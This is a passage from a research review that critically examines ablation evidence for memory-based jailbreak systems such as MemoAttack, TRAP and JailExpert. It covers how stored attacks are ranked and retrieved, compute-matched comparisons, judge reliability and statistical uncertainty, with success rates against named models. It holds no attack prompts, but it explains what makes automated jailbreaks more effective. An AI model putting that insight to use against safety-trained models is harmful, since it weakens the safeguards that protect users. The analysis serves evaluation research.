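| GPT-4.1 | 93.7% | 96.9% | 82.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2% | 13.9% | 19.6% | 26.8% |
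| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 64.4% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.8% | 41.9% | 30.1% | 38.5% |
| Average | 63.9% | 72.0% | 60.7% | 68.1% |

Ordering the procedures by record did better in all 16 comparisons, by about eight points on average. This is the most consistent result in the ablation literature, and it covers more recent target models than TRAP's ablation does. However, it concerns only selection. Both versions had the same 16 procedures, and no version was tested without them, so the figures don't measure how much the store itself contributes.

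The random version was not a live run. The team had already tried each procedure once on every goal, and it used those recorded outcomes to calculate the ASR that random orders would produce on average. That is a reasonable method here, because each procedure gets at most one attempt per goal in either version. It also makes it possible to work out when order can matter. If $m$ of the 16 procedures would succeed on a goal, the chance that ten drawn at random include at least one of them is

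$$P(m)=1-\binom{16-m}{10}\Big/\binom{16}{10}.$$

Random order has a 62.5% chance of success when only one procedure would work, 87.5% when two would and about 96% when three would. It is therefore almost as good as any other order for goals that several procedures can solve. A good ranking helps mainly with goals that only one or two procedures can solve, and it cannot help with goals that none can.

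Across all the target models and both benchmarks, trying all 16 procedures solved 72.6% of goals. That is roughly the most that any ordering of the procedures could achieve, and the averages of 72.0% and 68.1% are close to it. On GPT-5.4, the attack success rate stayed low in both versions because little in the library worked against that model.

MAGIC-14B, an open-weight model trained for safety against an automated attacker, shows the largest gain, at 24 points on AdvBench. The ranked version averaged 1.48 attempts per goal, with each failure counted as ten. Failures contribute about 0.44 of those 1.48 attempts, so nearly every success must have come on the first attempt. Most likely, one procedure worked on almost all the goals and most of the others rarely worked. Random order would include that procedure among its ten choices only 62.5% of the time, not far below the random version's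 71.3% success rate. With ranking, the procedure could move to first place within the first few goals and stay there.

The benefit in this case came from learning a weakness of the target model, not from matching an old attack to a particular request, as retrieval usually does. Without MAGIC-14B, the average gain from ranking falls to about six points on each benchmark, still a clear improvement. *ASTRA* suggests that detailed records help partly because retrieval cannot favour strategies that nearly worked if the store records only success or failure. *JailbreakSkill* and MemoAttack both use such partial progress.

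AutoRedTeamer was also tested with random selection, and its ASR was 12%, far below the 43% it achieved with no memory. In MemoAttack, random selection did better than no memory. The two findings are compatible because "random" and "no memory" mean different things in the two experiments. In AutoRedTeamer without memory, a language model still chose an attack that seemed to suit the request, and random selection removed that judgement as well. The drop from 43% to 12% therefore measures the language model's contribution, as Zhou and colleagues conclude. In MemoAttack, random selection filled a shortlist of strategies, and the attacker model could still decide which of them to use. A capable attacker model could therefore ignore a poor suggestion, which is not possible when the system chooses the attack itself.

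### Changing what the store contains

A few experiments kept the retrieval method the same and varied the stored entries. Wang and colleagues built four stores for JailExpert, each from the successes of a single earlier attack method, and compared JailExpert using each store with the original method on Llama 2-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Each cell in the table shows the original method's ASR, followed by JailExpert's ASR with the store built from that method.

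| Source method | Llama 2-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 36%, 26% | 62%, 58% | 57%, 72% |
| GPTFuzzer | 54%, 42% | 86%, 87% | 56%, 52% |
| ReNeLLM | 71%, 71% | 46%, 59% | 78%, 78% |
| Jailbroken | 43%, 85% | 73%, 84% | 30%, 51% |

A store of a method's past successes achieved a higher ASR than the method itself in six of the 12 comparisons, the same ASR in two and a lower one in four, although it usually needed fewer queries. The average gain is about six points, but all of it comes from Jailbroken, a series of attacks based on the work of Wei and colleagues. For the other three methods, the gains and losses add up to a net loss of one point over nine comparisons.

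These comparisons are not strict ablations, because JailExpert and the original method also differ in how they choose and order their attempts. GPTFuzzer keeps generating new variants that a store of old cases would lack, which may be why JailExpert did worse than GPTFuzzer on two of the three targets. Jailbroken relies on ready-made attacks, so JailExpert may have had more to gain by choosing well among them.

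Combining the four stores had a much larger effect. JailExpert then reached 97%, 96% and 96% on the three targets, compared with 85%, 87% and 78% for the best single-source store on each. Variety is one likely reason, since JailExpert can try a different kind of attack when one fails on a goal. *JailbreakSkill* found a similar gain with newer models. Its best single procedure in each setting solved 54.0% of goals overall, compared with 72.6% for all 16 together. But a combined store can also contain more groups of entries, which JailExpert tries in turn, so part of JailExpert's gain may come from extra attempts.

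JailExpert still had a high ASR when its store began with entries from failed attempts. Wang and colleagues filled the store from only 30% of the test requests and evaluated the system on the remaining 70%. With entries from failed attempts, ASR across three target models was between 78% and 96%, compared with 91% to 100% for the normal store. They attribute the high ASR to new cases that the system collects during the attack. If that is right, an ablation that only weakens the initial entries of a growing store will understate how much the system relies on stored attacks, because the system adds the missing entries while it runs.

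Older attack methods can benefit from their own successes without retrieval. GPTFuzzer normally starts from 77 seed templates. When Wang and colleagues replaced these with 48 templates taken from its earlier successful attacks, it did better against Llama 2-7B and used fewer queries. The search procedure stayed the same and the collection was smaller, so the improvement came from better starting templates. A system that stores past attacks and also retrieves from them can improve for the same reason, and anyone who simply compared its results with and without the store would attribute that improvement to retrieval.

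In one of MemoAttack's remaining ablations, Zhang and colleagues stopped the system from adapting the strategies in its memory or inventing new ones during a test. It solved 129 goals, 21 more than with no memory and 11 fewer than the full system. The strategies it had at the start were therefore enough for most of the benefit of memory, at least when it could use all 80 attempts. The restriction had a much larger effect within 20 attempts, where the system solved 75 goals, compared with 135 for the full system.

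In a portion of MemoAttack's logs covering 232 goals, adapted and invented strategies produced 117 of the 230 final successes, and unchanged ones produced 113. The ablation shows a loss of much less than half, because old strategies could often have solved the goals that the system happened to solve with new ones. The logs also don't allow a fair comparison of how well each kind of strategy works. Reuse succeeded in 28% of selections and invention in 10%, but MemoAttack favours reuse when known strategies are working and invention when the search has stalled, so new strategies tend to face the harder cases.

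The growth of MemoAttack's set of strategies also seems to need some control. Without its rules for putting strategies on probation, promoting them and retiring them, MemoAttack solved 123 goals, six fewer than when it could not create or adapt strategies at all. The gap is small, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare these two versions goal by goal, but it fits their explanation that weak and outdated strategies otherwise keep competing with better ones for attempts.

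## Comparing at equal cost with attacks that keep no store

Papers about attack stores usually compare the new system with older attacks and report a higher success rate for the new one. Besides the store, the difference can also come from the attacker model, the attempt budget, preparation before the test, or a judge that suits one system better. Two 2026 studies reran the same pair of older attacks and ranked them in opposite orders, which shows how much these conditions matter.

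### One pair of attacks, two rankings

Two papers used AutoDAN-Turbo, which has a strategy library, and TAP, which keeps no store, as baselines on AdvBench. Zhang and colleagues compared them with MemoAttack and allowed up to 80 attempts per goal. *JailbreakSkill* compared them with its own system and allowed up to ten calls to the target model per goal.

| | 80-attempt test | 10-call test |
|---|---|---|
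| ASR of AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.3% to 81.3% | 33.6% on average |
| ASR of TAP | 52.7% to 57.3% | 70.9% on average |
| Target models | Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.1, Qwen3.5 | Eight others |
| Attacker model | 480 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| What counts towards the limit | Every candidate prompt, including discarded ones | Only calls to the target model |
| AutoDAN-Turbo's warm-up | Finished before the test and not counted | Very short and probably counted |

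The choice of target models probably does not explain why the two tests disagree. AutoDAN-Turbo did better on all three targets in the first test, and TAP did better on all eight in the second. If the ranking depended on the target, at least one of the tests would probably have had mixed results. But the tests have no target in common, so they cannot rule this out.

The effect of the call limit is easier to check because *JailbreakSkill* also reports results at 30 calls for five of its targets. These are the average rates for those five targets at both limits.

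| Benchmark and limit | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 10 calls | 62.8% | 26.5% |
| AdvBench, 30 calls | 75.1% | 52.5% |
| HarmBench, 10 calls | 39.8% | 17.9% |
| HarmBench, 30 calls | 51.1% | 39.7% |

With more calls, TAP's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo shrinks from 36 points to 23 on AdvBench and from 22 to 11 on HarmBench. On one target, Claude Sonnet 4.6, AutoDAN-Turbo overtakes TAP on HarmBench at 30 calls, by 51.8% to 42.5%. A larger budget therefore helps AutoDAN-Turbo more than TAP, which probably explains part of the reversal. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since AutoDAN-Turbo solved at most 26% of goals on Qwen3.5 within ten attempts but eventually solved 81%.

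TAP's results are harder to explain. In the 80-attempt test, it solved fewer goals despite having more attempts and a far larger attacker model. This may be partly because the studies count attempts differently. TAP discards many candidate prompts before they reach the target, and only Zhang and colleagues count those against the limit. In the ten-call test, TAP made about six calls per goal to the target and about 39 others to draft, evaluate and prune prompts.

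TAP's results in the 80-attempt test were also unusually uneven. Zhang and colleagues randomly divided the 150 goals into three groups of 50, and TAP's ASR had a standard deviation of 22 to 23 points across the groups on every target. Random division alone would produce about seven points. Something else probably affected some of the TAP runs, so TAP's average ASR may be a poor measure of what the method can do.

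Preparation is the most likely reason for AutoDAN-Turbo's poor showing in the ten-call test. The *JailbreakSkill* team gave it two warm-up rounds and three later rounds, with up to six iterations in each. These settings multiply out to exactly the 30-call limit:

$$(2+3)\times 6=30.$$

The team do not explain how they counted warm-up calls, but the settings suggest that warm-up counts towards the limit and takes up to the first 12 calls. If so, a ten-call run would end before AutoDAN-Turbo had begun to use its library, and the result would provide almost no evidence about retrieval.

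Even the full 30 calls are few compared with the original experiments, in which Liu and colleagues allowed up to 750 iterations per HarmBench goal before the final evaluation. In those experiments, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 56.4% on HarmBench and TAP averaged 26.0%.

The small attacker model is a less convincing explanation. Liu and colleagues got their 56.4% with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and only 57.7% with a 70-billion-parameter one. A small model can evidently use a well-developed library, but their experiment doesn't show whether it can build a useful library in a few calls.

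Neither study's results can show whether differences in implementation contributed to the reversal. *JailbreakSkill* ran all the rival attacks through OpenRT, an open-source red-teaming framework whose versions may behave differently from those Zhang and colleagues used. Testing this would require running both versions of each attack on the same target. Repeating the ten-call test after giving AutoDAN-Turbo a long warm-up would show how much of the reversal comes from preparation.

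### What it costs to fill the store

Zhang and colleagues started scoring only after each system with a memory had finished its preparation. That is reasonable for a red team that will use the store for years, but it leaves out the preparation itself, which TAP does not need. They report that MemoAttack prepared until it had succeeded on 50 separate goals, which took 1,145 attempts, but they do not report how much preparation AutoDAN-Turbo needed.

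If preparation takes $F$ attempts and test goal $i$ takes $c_i$, the average cost per goal after $n$ goals is

$$\bar c(n)=\frac{F+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i}{n}.$$

The table applies this to MemoAttack's run of 400 goals against Qwen3.5.

| Test goals | Attempts on test goals | Attempts including preparation | Preparation's share | Average per goal, including preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 987 | 2,132 | 53.7% | 42.6 |
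| 100 | 1,851 | 2,996 | 38.2% | 30.0 |
| 200 | 3,461 | 4,606 | 24.9% | 23.0 |
| 400 | 5,664 | 6,809 | 16.8% | 17.0 |

The version of MemoAttack without memory, which needs no preparation, averaged 40.7 attempts per goal on 150 of these goals. The full system averaged slightly more than that over the first 50 goals and about a quarter less over the first 100, so its memory started to save attempts overall a little after the fiftieth goal. By then it was already using fewer attempts per goal than TAP, which averaged 54.3. A red team with only 20 goals would have used fewer attempts without the store, although it would probably have solved fewer of the goals.

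Preparation does not explain MemoAttack's lead over TAP in the main test. The 1,145 preparation attempts average 7.6 for each of the 150 goals. Adding that many to TAP's limit of 80 would be very unlikely to close the 41-point gap on Qwen3.5.

MemoAttack also needed fewer attempts per goal as it went on. Its average over the most recent 50 goals fell from 19.74 attempts when first measured to 10.92 at the end, though not steadily. It averaged 17.3 attempts in the first half of the run and 11.0 in the second.

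We would expect this fall if the store were improving, but two other things could contribute. A later goal is more likely to be a near-duplicate of one the system has already solved. Failures also raise the average a lot, because each one uses up to 80 attempts. Replacing an 80-attempt failure with a 12-attempt success lowers a 50-goal average by about 1.4, so six fewer failures would account for almost the whole fall. Fewer failures would still be an improvement, but a different one from solving the same goals faster. Running the memory-free version over the same 400 goals in the same order would show whether the later goals were easier.

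### Attempts to success

Many papers also report how many attempts an attack needs to succeed. For their main measure of effort, Zhang and colleagues average this number over the goals each system solved. This can be misleading because the systems solve different goals, and a stronger attack usually solves harder ones.

Suppose two attacks each try ten goals with a limit of 80 attempts per goal. The first solves two easy goals in five attempts each and fails on the rest. The second solves the same two just as quickly, solves six harder ones in 40 attempts each, and fails on the other two. Over solved goals only, the first attack averages five attempts and the second about 31, although the second did at least as well on every goal. If each failure counts as 80 attempts, the averages over all ten goals are 65 for the first attack and 41 for the second.

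Something similar happened in MemoAttack's ablations. The version without memory averaged 25.4 attempts per solved goal, slightly fewer than the 26.0 for the version that selected from memory at random. Averaged over all goals, random selection took fewer attempts (37.5 against 40.7) because it solved ten more goals.

One can also compare two systems only on goals that both solved. This is fair for each goal, but it leaves out every goal that only one system solved, where a store might matter most. An average over all goals includes those, but it depends on the attempt limit, because a failure counts as 80 attempts under a limit of 80 and as 20 under a limit of 20, however many the attack would have needed.

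Zhang and colleagues report all three averages, and MemoAttack used fewer attempts than each rival on all of them, though the difference varies a good deal. Compared with AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen3.5, MemoAttack used 20% fewer attempts on the goals that each system solved, 20% fewer on the 117 that both solved and 39% fewer over all 150. The last figure is larger mainly because AutoDAN-Turbo failed more often. *JailbreakSkill* averages over all goals and counts each failure as using the full budget, so its averages should not be compared with averages over successes.

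### New entries that arrive with extra calls

In *JailbreakSkill*'s second stage, when the system adds new procedures, average ASR on AdvBench rose from 56.7% to 74.2% across five targets. The paper attributes this 17.5-point gain to the new procedures, but the call limit also rose from 10 to 30. Three rivals that keep no store had the same increase in calls, so their gains show the effect of extra attempts without new procedures. All figures in the table are percentage points.

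| Attack | AdvBench, all five targets | AdvBench, GPT-5.4 | AdvBench, other four targets | HarmBench, all five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakSkill*'s system | 17.5 | 48.6 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| TAP | 12.3 | 8.9 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 16.4 | 16.2 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| PAIR | 13.3 | 15.8 | 12.7 | 10.3 |

ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and places them in scenarios, gained almost as much on AdvBench and more on HarmBench. Most of the evidence about new entries in the 17.5 points comes from GPT-5.4. The system's AdvBench gain on GPT-5.4 was three times that of any of these rivals, so extra calls alone are unlikely to explain it. On the other four targets, the system gained less than all three rivals, partly because it had already solved 97% of goals on GPT-4.1.

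The second stage also brings in a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnoses the failures and writes the new procedures, while the rival methods use a 7-billion-parameter attacker. The team had a practical reason not to give the rivals Claude, since a safety-trained model might refuse to write jailbreaks directly. Even so, some of the gain may come from Claude's ability rather than from reusing experience. A more informative control would give the system 20 more calls per goal with fresh rewrites from its original 16 procedures.

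At 30 calls, TAP, which stores nothing, averaged 75.1% on AdvBench, slightly above the 74.2% for *JailbreakSkill*'s system. On HarmBench, the system reached 67.9%, ahead of ReNeLLM at 63.5% and TAP at 51.1%.

The system's advantage is clearer in the work done outside the target model. Across both benchmarks, TAP used about 102 calls per goal to write, evaluate and prune prompts, while *JailbreakSkill*'s system used about eight to write prompts and less than half a call to diagnose failures and write new procedures. Ready-made procedures therefore save much searching, even where they don't raise ASR. These counts exclude the work of assembling the initial library.

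### TRAP against attacks from outside

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared TRAP with TAP, PAIR, FlipAttack and AutoDAN on all 520 AdvBench goals. FlipAttack applies a fixed transformation to the text. AutoDAN, which predates AutoDAN-Turbo, evolves prompts and has no strategy library. None of the attacks succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. TRAP had the highest ASR on the other six targets, usually by a wide margin.

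| Target model | TRAP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | AutoDAN, 42.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.2% | TAP, 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | TAP, 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.9% | AutoDAN, 25.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% | AutoDAN, 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | AutoDAN, 9.6% |

All the attacks had the same targets and the same judge, but not the same number of queries. TRAP made up to ten attempts per goal, while each of the other attacks used the settings from its original paper. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh acknowledge this and base their claims about TRAP's components on the ablations instead. The mismatch could favour TRAP or the other attacks, since some of them may have made more than ten attempts and others fewer.

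The rivals' scores also look low beside results elsewhere. TAP succeeded on 4.2% of goals against Gemini 2.5 Flash here, but on 73.5% against the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in *JailbreakSkill*'s ten-call test. The models and judges differ, but a gap that large suggests that the set-up matters at least as much as the attack. A new system can therefore look far better than TAP in one paper and no better in another, even if its store works equally well in both.

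This lead depends little on retrieval, except on GPT-4o-mini. In the 52-goal ablation, TRAP without retrieval still had a far higher ASR on the other five targets than the best rival had on the full benchmark. On GPT-4o-mini, its ASR was about the same as AutoDAN's, so the lead there may come entirely from the retrieved examples.

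## What counts as success and how certain the difference is

Most reported gains from stored attacks depend on a single judge and a single run. The judge may misclassify a response, and the number of successes on a test of 52 or 150 goals can vary by several through chance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate problems in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A confidence interval accounts for chance, but it can't correct for a judge that measures the wrong thing.

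### How a judge can create or erase a gain

If the judge mistakenly accepts even one failed response, the goal counts as a success in the attack success rate (ASR). With a judge that wrongly accepts 2% of failed responses, the chance of at least one false success is 18% over 10 independent failed attempts and 80% over 80 such attempts.

Retrieval could raise the measured success rate without producing any more jailbreaks. Suppose that retrieved examples lead the target to write long, confident answers that contain nothing useful, and that this raises the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 3% per attempt. Over ten attempts per goal, the share of goals falsely counted as successes would rise from 9.6% to 26.3%.

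It can be hard to tell false successes from real ones that only appear with repeated sampling. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, took up to five outputs per prompt from small models and counted a success if automatic rules labeled any of them unsafe. The measured rate rose with the number of outputs, with most of the increase coming by about the third, and they conclude that testing a single output underestimates a model's vulnerability. That is plausible, but more outputs also create more chances for the rules to label a safe output unsafe.

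Human labels can separate the two explanations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had accepted as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) The human standard was not especially strict, since it counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong. Many of the false successes came from attacks that sample heavily, including one that tried up to 10,000 times per request.

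The same study found that, on difficult cases, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. Every response had already passed one judge, so the sample left out the plain refusals that judges usually recognise. The researchers also balanced the sample between harmful and harmless responses.

The risk is greater when the judge that scores the result also chooses which response to score. Chouldechova and colleagues compared two ways of scoring repeated samples on 100 harmful prompts. In one, a separate model picked the most promising response and the judge scored it. In the other, the judge did both. On the same responses, the second method can never give a lower ASR, because it counts a success whenever the judge accepts at least one of them.

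TRAP and MemoAttack both run this risk because each uses one evaluator both to guide the search and to calculate the ASR. A false success that enters a growing store can also influence later attacks. TRAP's retrieval ablation avoids part of this problem because its store was fixed, although entries still needed a high enough judge score to be retrieved.

A judge can also hide a real gain. Let $\pi$ be the true share of goals whose final response is a jailbreak, $a$ the share of real jailbreaks that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of other responses that it rejects. The measured rate is then

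$$r=a\pi+(1-b)(1-\pi).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same with and without retrieval, the measured gain is

$$r_1-r_0=(a+b-1)(\pi_1-\pi_0)=(2B-1)(\pi_1-\pi_0),$$

where $B=(a+b)/2$ is the judge's balanced accuracy. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 would therefore report a true gain of 20 points as about 9.6. The formula fails if retrieval changes the kind of response that the judge sees, and then the measured gain could be too large or too small.

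### Nine judges on one set of responses

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh used nine automated judges to label the same responses. Three people also labelled each response without seeing the automated labels, and a majority vote settled any disagreement among them. The table leaves out Claude Opus 5, which declined to classify some of the responses.

| Judge | Labelled as jailbroken | Balanced accuracy | Jailbreaks accepted, of 55 | Other responses accepted, of 65 |
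|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 0.922 | 49 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 41.7% | 0.921 | 48 | 2 |
| PAIR's judge | 34.2% | 0.822 | 38 | 3 |
| TAP's judge | 29.2% | 0.801 | 34 | 1 |
| FlipAttack's judge | 23.3% | 0.738 | 27 | 1 |
| TRAP's evaluator | 32.5% | 0.737 | 32 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.3% | 0.729 | 54 | 34 |
| AutoDAN's refusal-word rule | 79.2% | 0.642 | 52 | 43 |
| Human majority | 45.8% | | | |

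The counts in the last two columns are reconstructed from the published percentages, which all fit a set of 120 responses, 55 of them jailbreaks by majority vote. For a set of that size, the counts reproduce every balanced accuracy.

TRAP's evaluator was stricter than the human raters. It missed 23 of the 55 jailbreaks and wrongly accepted seven other responses, so it would understate the ASR on a similar mix of responses. But those seven were 18% of the responses it accepted. Balanced accuracy alone does not show whether a judge accepts too many responses or too few. FlipAttack's judge and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same balanced accuracy, but one labelled 23% of the responses as jailbroken and the other 73%.

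Some of the disagreement comes from chance in the judging. PAIR's and TAP's judges use the same model, rubric and inputs, but they differ by five percentage points. In an example from Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, one judge gave a response the highest score and the other gave it the lowest.

The judges also define success differently. TRAP's rubric describes a 7, its threshold for success, as "partial steps, missing important details". The judges from PAIR, TAP and FlipAttack require a 10. TRAP's evaluator also checks the attack prompt's format and can lower the score for it, even if the response meets the goal. In the worked example, it gave FlipAttack's response a 4, while seven of the other eight judges counted it as a success. FlipAttack's ASR of 1% or less in TRAP's main comparison may therefore be partly due to this check.

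When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh rescored the outputs of all five attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B, TRAP scored highest under its own evaluator, but no attack scored highest under every judge. They did not rescore the runs with and without retrieval. TRAP's evaluator uses GPT-4o-mini, which is also the target on which TRAP succeeded on 20 more goals with retrieval. Any leniency GPT-4o-mini shows towards its own style of answer would affect both runs, so it doesn't necessarily explain the gain. Still, rescoring those two runs with GPT-5.2 or the HarmBench classifier would be an inexpensive way to check this gain, which is the largest in the ablation.

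### What the expert review of MemoAttack covered

Zhang and colleagues had three outside researchers review 100 responses from MemoAttack's tests on Kimi K2.5. The sample contained ten responses at each score from 1 to 10, and the reviewers did not know the evaluator's scores or which systems had produced the responses. The evaluator's scores differed from the reviewers' average by a mean of 0.55 points and were within one point of it for 92% of responses. The reviewers' average was higher than the evaluator's score for 74% of responses and lower for 17%, which suggests that the evaluator's scores are conservative.

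This is good evidence that the evaluator can rank responses, but the ASR counts only a score of 10 as a success, and only ten of the 100 responses had that score. Even if the experts had confirmed all ten, the rate of false successes could be substantial. If it were 26%, ten confirmations in a row would happen about 5% of the time, since $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$.

The apparent caution can't extend to these ten responses either, because experts can't score above 10 and could only disagree by scoring lower. Reviewing 100 responses that the evaluator had scored 9 or 10 would test the decision more directly. Including responses from Qwen3.5, the target in the memory ablation, would also help because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges can become less reliable when the target model changes.

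### How likely the gains are to be chance

MemoAttack's ablation used the same 150 goals with and without memory, so we can compare the outcomes goal by goal.

| | Solved without memory | Not solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with memory | 106 | 34 |
| Not solved with memory | 2 | 8 |

McNemar's test uses only the 36 goals on which the two versions disagreed. If memory made no difference, each of these goals would be equally likely to favour either version, like a fair coin toss. The exact test finds the probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 2, in either direction:

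$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{36}{0}+\binom{36}{1}+\binom{36}{2}}{2^{36}}=\frac{2\times667}{68{,}719{,}476{,}736}\approx1.9\times10^{-8}.$$

The p-value is about two in 100 million. It measures how surprising the split would be if memory had no effect, but gives little information about the size of the effect. An approximate 95% interval for the gain, calculated from the same table, runs from 14 to 28 percentage points.

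The same test gives $p\approx0.00001$ for MemoAttack's normal selection against random selection, where the split was 24 to 2. The evidence that a store helps without good selection is much weaker. Random selection solved ten more goals than no memory, a gain of about seven percentage points with an approximate interval from −3 to +16. An earlier version of the paper had a similar result on another target, where random selection solved 61 of 72 goals and the attack without memory solved 59.

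Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh publish totals but not which goals each version of TRAP solved, so a paired test isn't possible. Treating the two runs as separate samples of $n$ goals gives the rough interval

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_0)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the success rates with and without retrieval. For Llama 4 Scout, where TRAP solved 41 goals with retrieval and 34 without, the gain at 1.9 points per goal is 13.5 points and the interval runs from about −4 to +31. For GPT-4o-mini, with 32 goals against 12, the gain is 38.5 points and the interval runs from about +21 to +56. These intervals are approximations made from the published totals.

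The totals also limit the p-values a paired test could have given. On Llama 4 Scout, retrieval might have solved seven extra goals and lost none, which would give $p=0.016$, or solved 18 new goals and lost 11, which would give $p=0.26$. Finding where the result lies between these extremes would require the outcome for each goal. On GPT-4o-mini, even the least favourable case gives $p\approx0.004$. Multiplying this by seven, a cautious correction for testing seven targets, gives about 0.03. Chance in the outcomes of individual goals is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain on GPT-4o-mini, but it could explain the gain on Llama 4 Scout.

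### Repeat runs and goals that share experience

All these calculations treat each goal as a separate trial, so they account for chance on individual goals but not for chance that affects a whole run, such as finding a good strategy early.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ran the main version of TRAP three times on 30 goals, with a different random seed each time. The attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 43.3%, 43.3% and 53.3%, a range of ten points, or three goals. The range on DeepSeek-V3.2 was 3.3 points. They found no significant difference between any two seeds, but they note that this does not show the runs were equivalent. They did not report repeat runs without retrieval, so how much the gain from retrieval varies between runs is unknown.

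In the same ablation, the main version of TRAP, which adds new successes to its store, solved 23 of the 52 goals on GPT-4o-mini. That is 11 more than without retrieval but nine fewer than with a fixed store, so the gain from retrieval is 21 points (rough interval +3 to +39) instead of 38. Across the six targets on which any attack succeeded, TRAP solved 243 goals with the growing store, 261 with the fixed store and 234 without retrieval. Adding new successes may have made the store worse, or the fixed-store run may have been lucky, and one run of each is not enough to tell which.

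Goals in a sequence are not independent when experience carries over. A system that discovers an effective strategy on the fifth of 150 goals can use it on 145 more, but only on 30 more if it discovers it on the 120th. Like TRAP, MemoAttack keeps its goals in a fixed order, so its results don't average over different orders and could reflect an unusually helpful one.

Statisticians often describe this kind of dependence as a loss of effective sample size. If goals fall into groups of $m$, and outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ goals carry about as much information as

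$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. No study reports $\rho$, but an invented value shows the scale of the problem. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 150 goals are worth about 54, and the interval for MemoAttack's memory gain widens from 14–28 points to about 10–33. The gain would remain clear, although the p-value of two in 100 million would overstate the evidence.

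Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations across three groups of 50 goals, not across repeated runs on the same goals. A better test would run the entire sequence several times with and without the store, using new seeds and a new order each time. Each pair of runs would give one estimate of the gain, and the spread of these estimates would include the effects of order and early luck.

### Overlap between the store and the test

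If stored goals resemble test goals, an ablation counts the advantage of near-duplicates as part of the store's benefit. The studies took different precautions.

| System | How the study separated stored material from test goals | Overlap that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| TRAP | Filters removed direct encodings of benchmark goals, refusals and near-duplicate prompts | Reworded versions of test goals |
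| MemoAttack | Preparation and main-test goals came from separate parts of AdvBench | Similar goals in both parts |
| JailExpert | The first cases came from a different benchmark | Similar requests in both benchmarks |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | The first library came from 50 separate requests | Later library building used the HarmBench goals in the final evaluation |
| *JailbreakSkill* | The initial procedures omitted the original attack prompts | Second-stage procedures came from failures on test goals |

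TRAP's filter for near-duplicates compares the text of prompts, so it can miss prompts that pursue nearly the same goal in different words. Some of the stored prompts came from successful outputs of other attack methods, which researchers often test on the same public benchmarks. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh say that the run without retrieval isolates the contribution of the stored prompts. It measures their total contribution, but not how much comes from transferring an attack to a new request and how much from finding a similar request in the store.

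A random split of AdvBench has the same weakness. MemoAttack's preparation pool contains 100 of the 520 goals. If a test goal has three near-duplicates elsewhere in the benchmark, the chance that at least one is in that pool is

$$1-\frac{419\times418\times417}{519\times518\times517}\approx47\%.$$

Separate pools also don't remove duplicates within the test, which matter for MemoAttack, TRAP's main version and JailExpert because their stores grow during the test.

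Zhang and colleagues describe a pool of 300 goals for formally testing MemoAttack, but their figures on the resources used in preparation come from a longer run of 400 goals. They don't make clear whether the other 100 all came from the 120 goals outside both the test and preparation pools or included some from the preparation pool. This doesn't affect the 150-goal ablation, but the fall in attempts over the longer run would be less impressive if the system had prepared on some of the same goals.

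Researchers could measure the effect of overlap by removing every stored entry whose goal is too similar to the current one, then repeating the test with stricter similarity limits. A gain that remained under the strictest limit would be good evidence of transfer to new requests. If the store grows during the run, the entries added would need the same filter.

### Figures that changed between versions

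Some headline results have changed since first publication. An earlier version of the MemoAttack paper reported an average ASR of 98.00% over three targets with 50 goals each. The current version uses 150 goals per target and reports 93.33% to 96.67%. It also replaces one target, MiniMax M2.5, with MiniMax M2.1, so the new results are not a strict replication of the earlier ones.

The other results changed more. MemoAttack's average lead over the strongest rival on each target fell from 14.7 points to 10.9, partly because the rivals did better. On Kimi K2.5, which appears in both versions, the average number of attempts per solved goal rose from 4.6 to 10.6. The drop from removing memory grew from 16.7 points to 21.3, but the first figure comes from 72 goals on Kimi K2.5 and the second from 150 goals on Qwen3.5, so the larger drop could reflect the change of target.

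The November 2025 conference version of JailExpert, by Wang and colleagues, claims an average increase of 24% in ASR over the leading rival, up from the 17% reported in the earlier preprint. The 24% figure compares whole attack systems, and the abstract doesn't specify whether it means percentage points or a relative increase.

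## Where stored attacks stop helping

A store of earlier attacks can raise the attack success rate (ASR) only if one of them works on the target or helps the attacker model find one that does. Even then, the store may add little if the attack already succeeds on nearly every goal without it, and entries that once helped can stop helping.

### Targets with no foothold or no headroom

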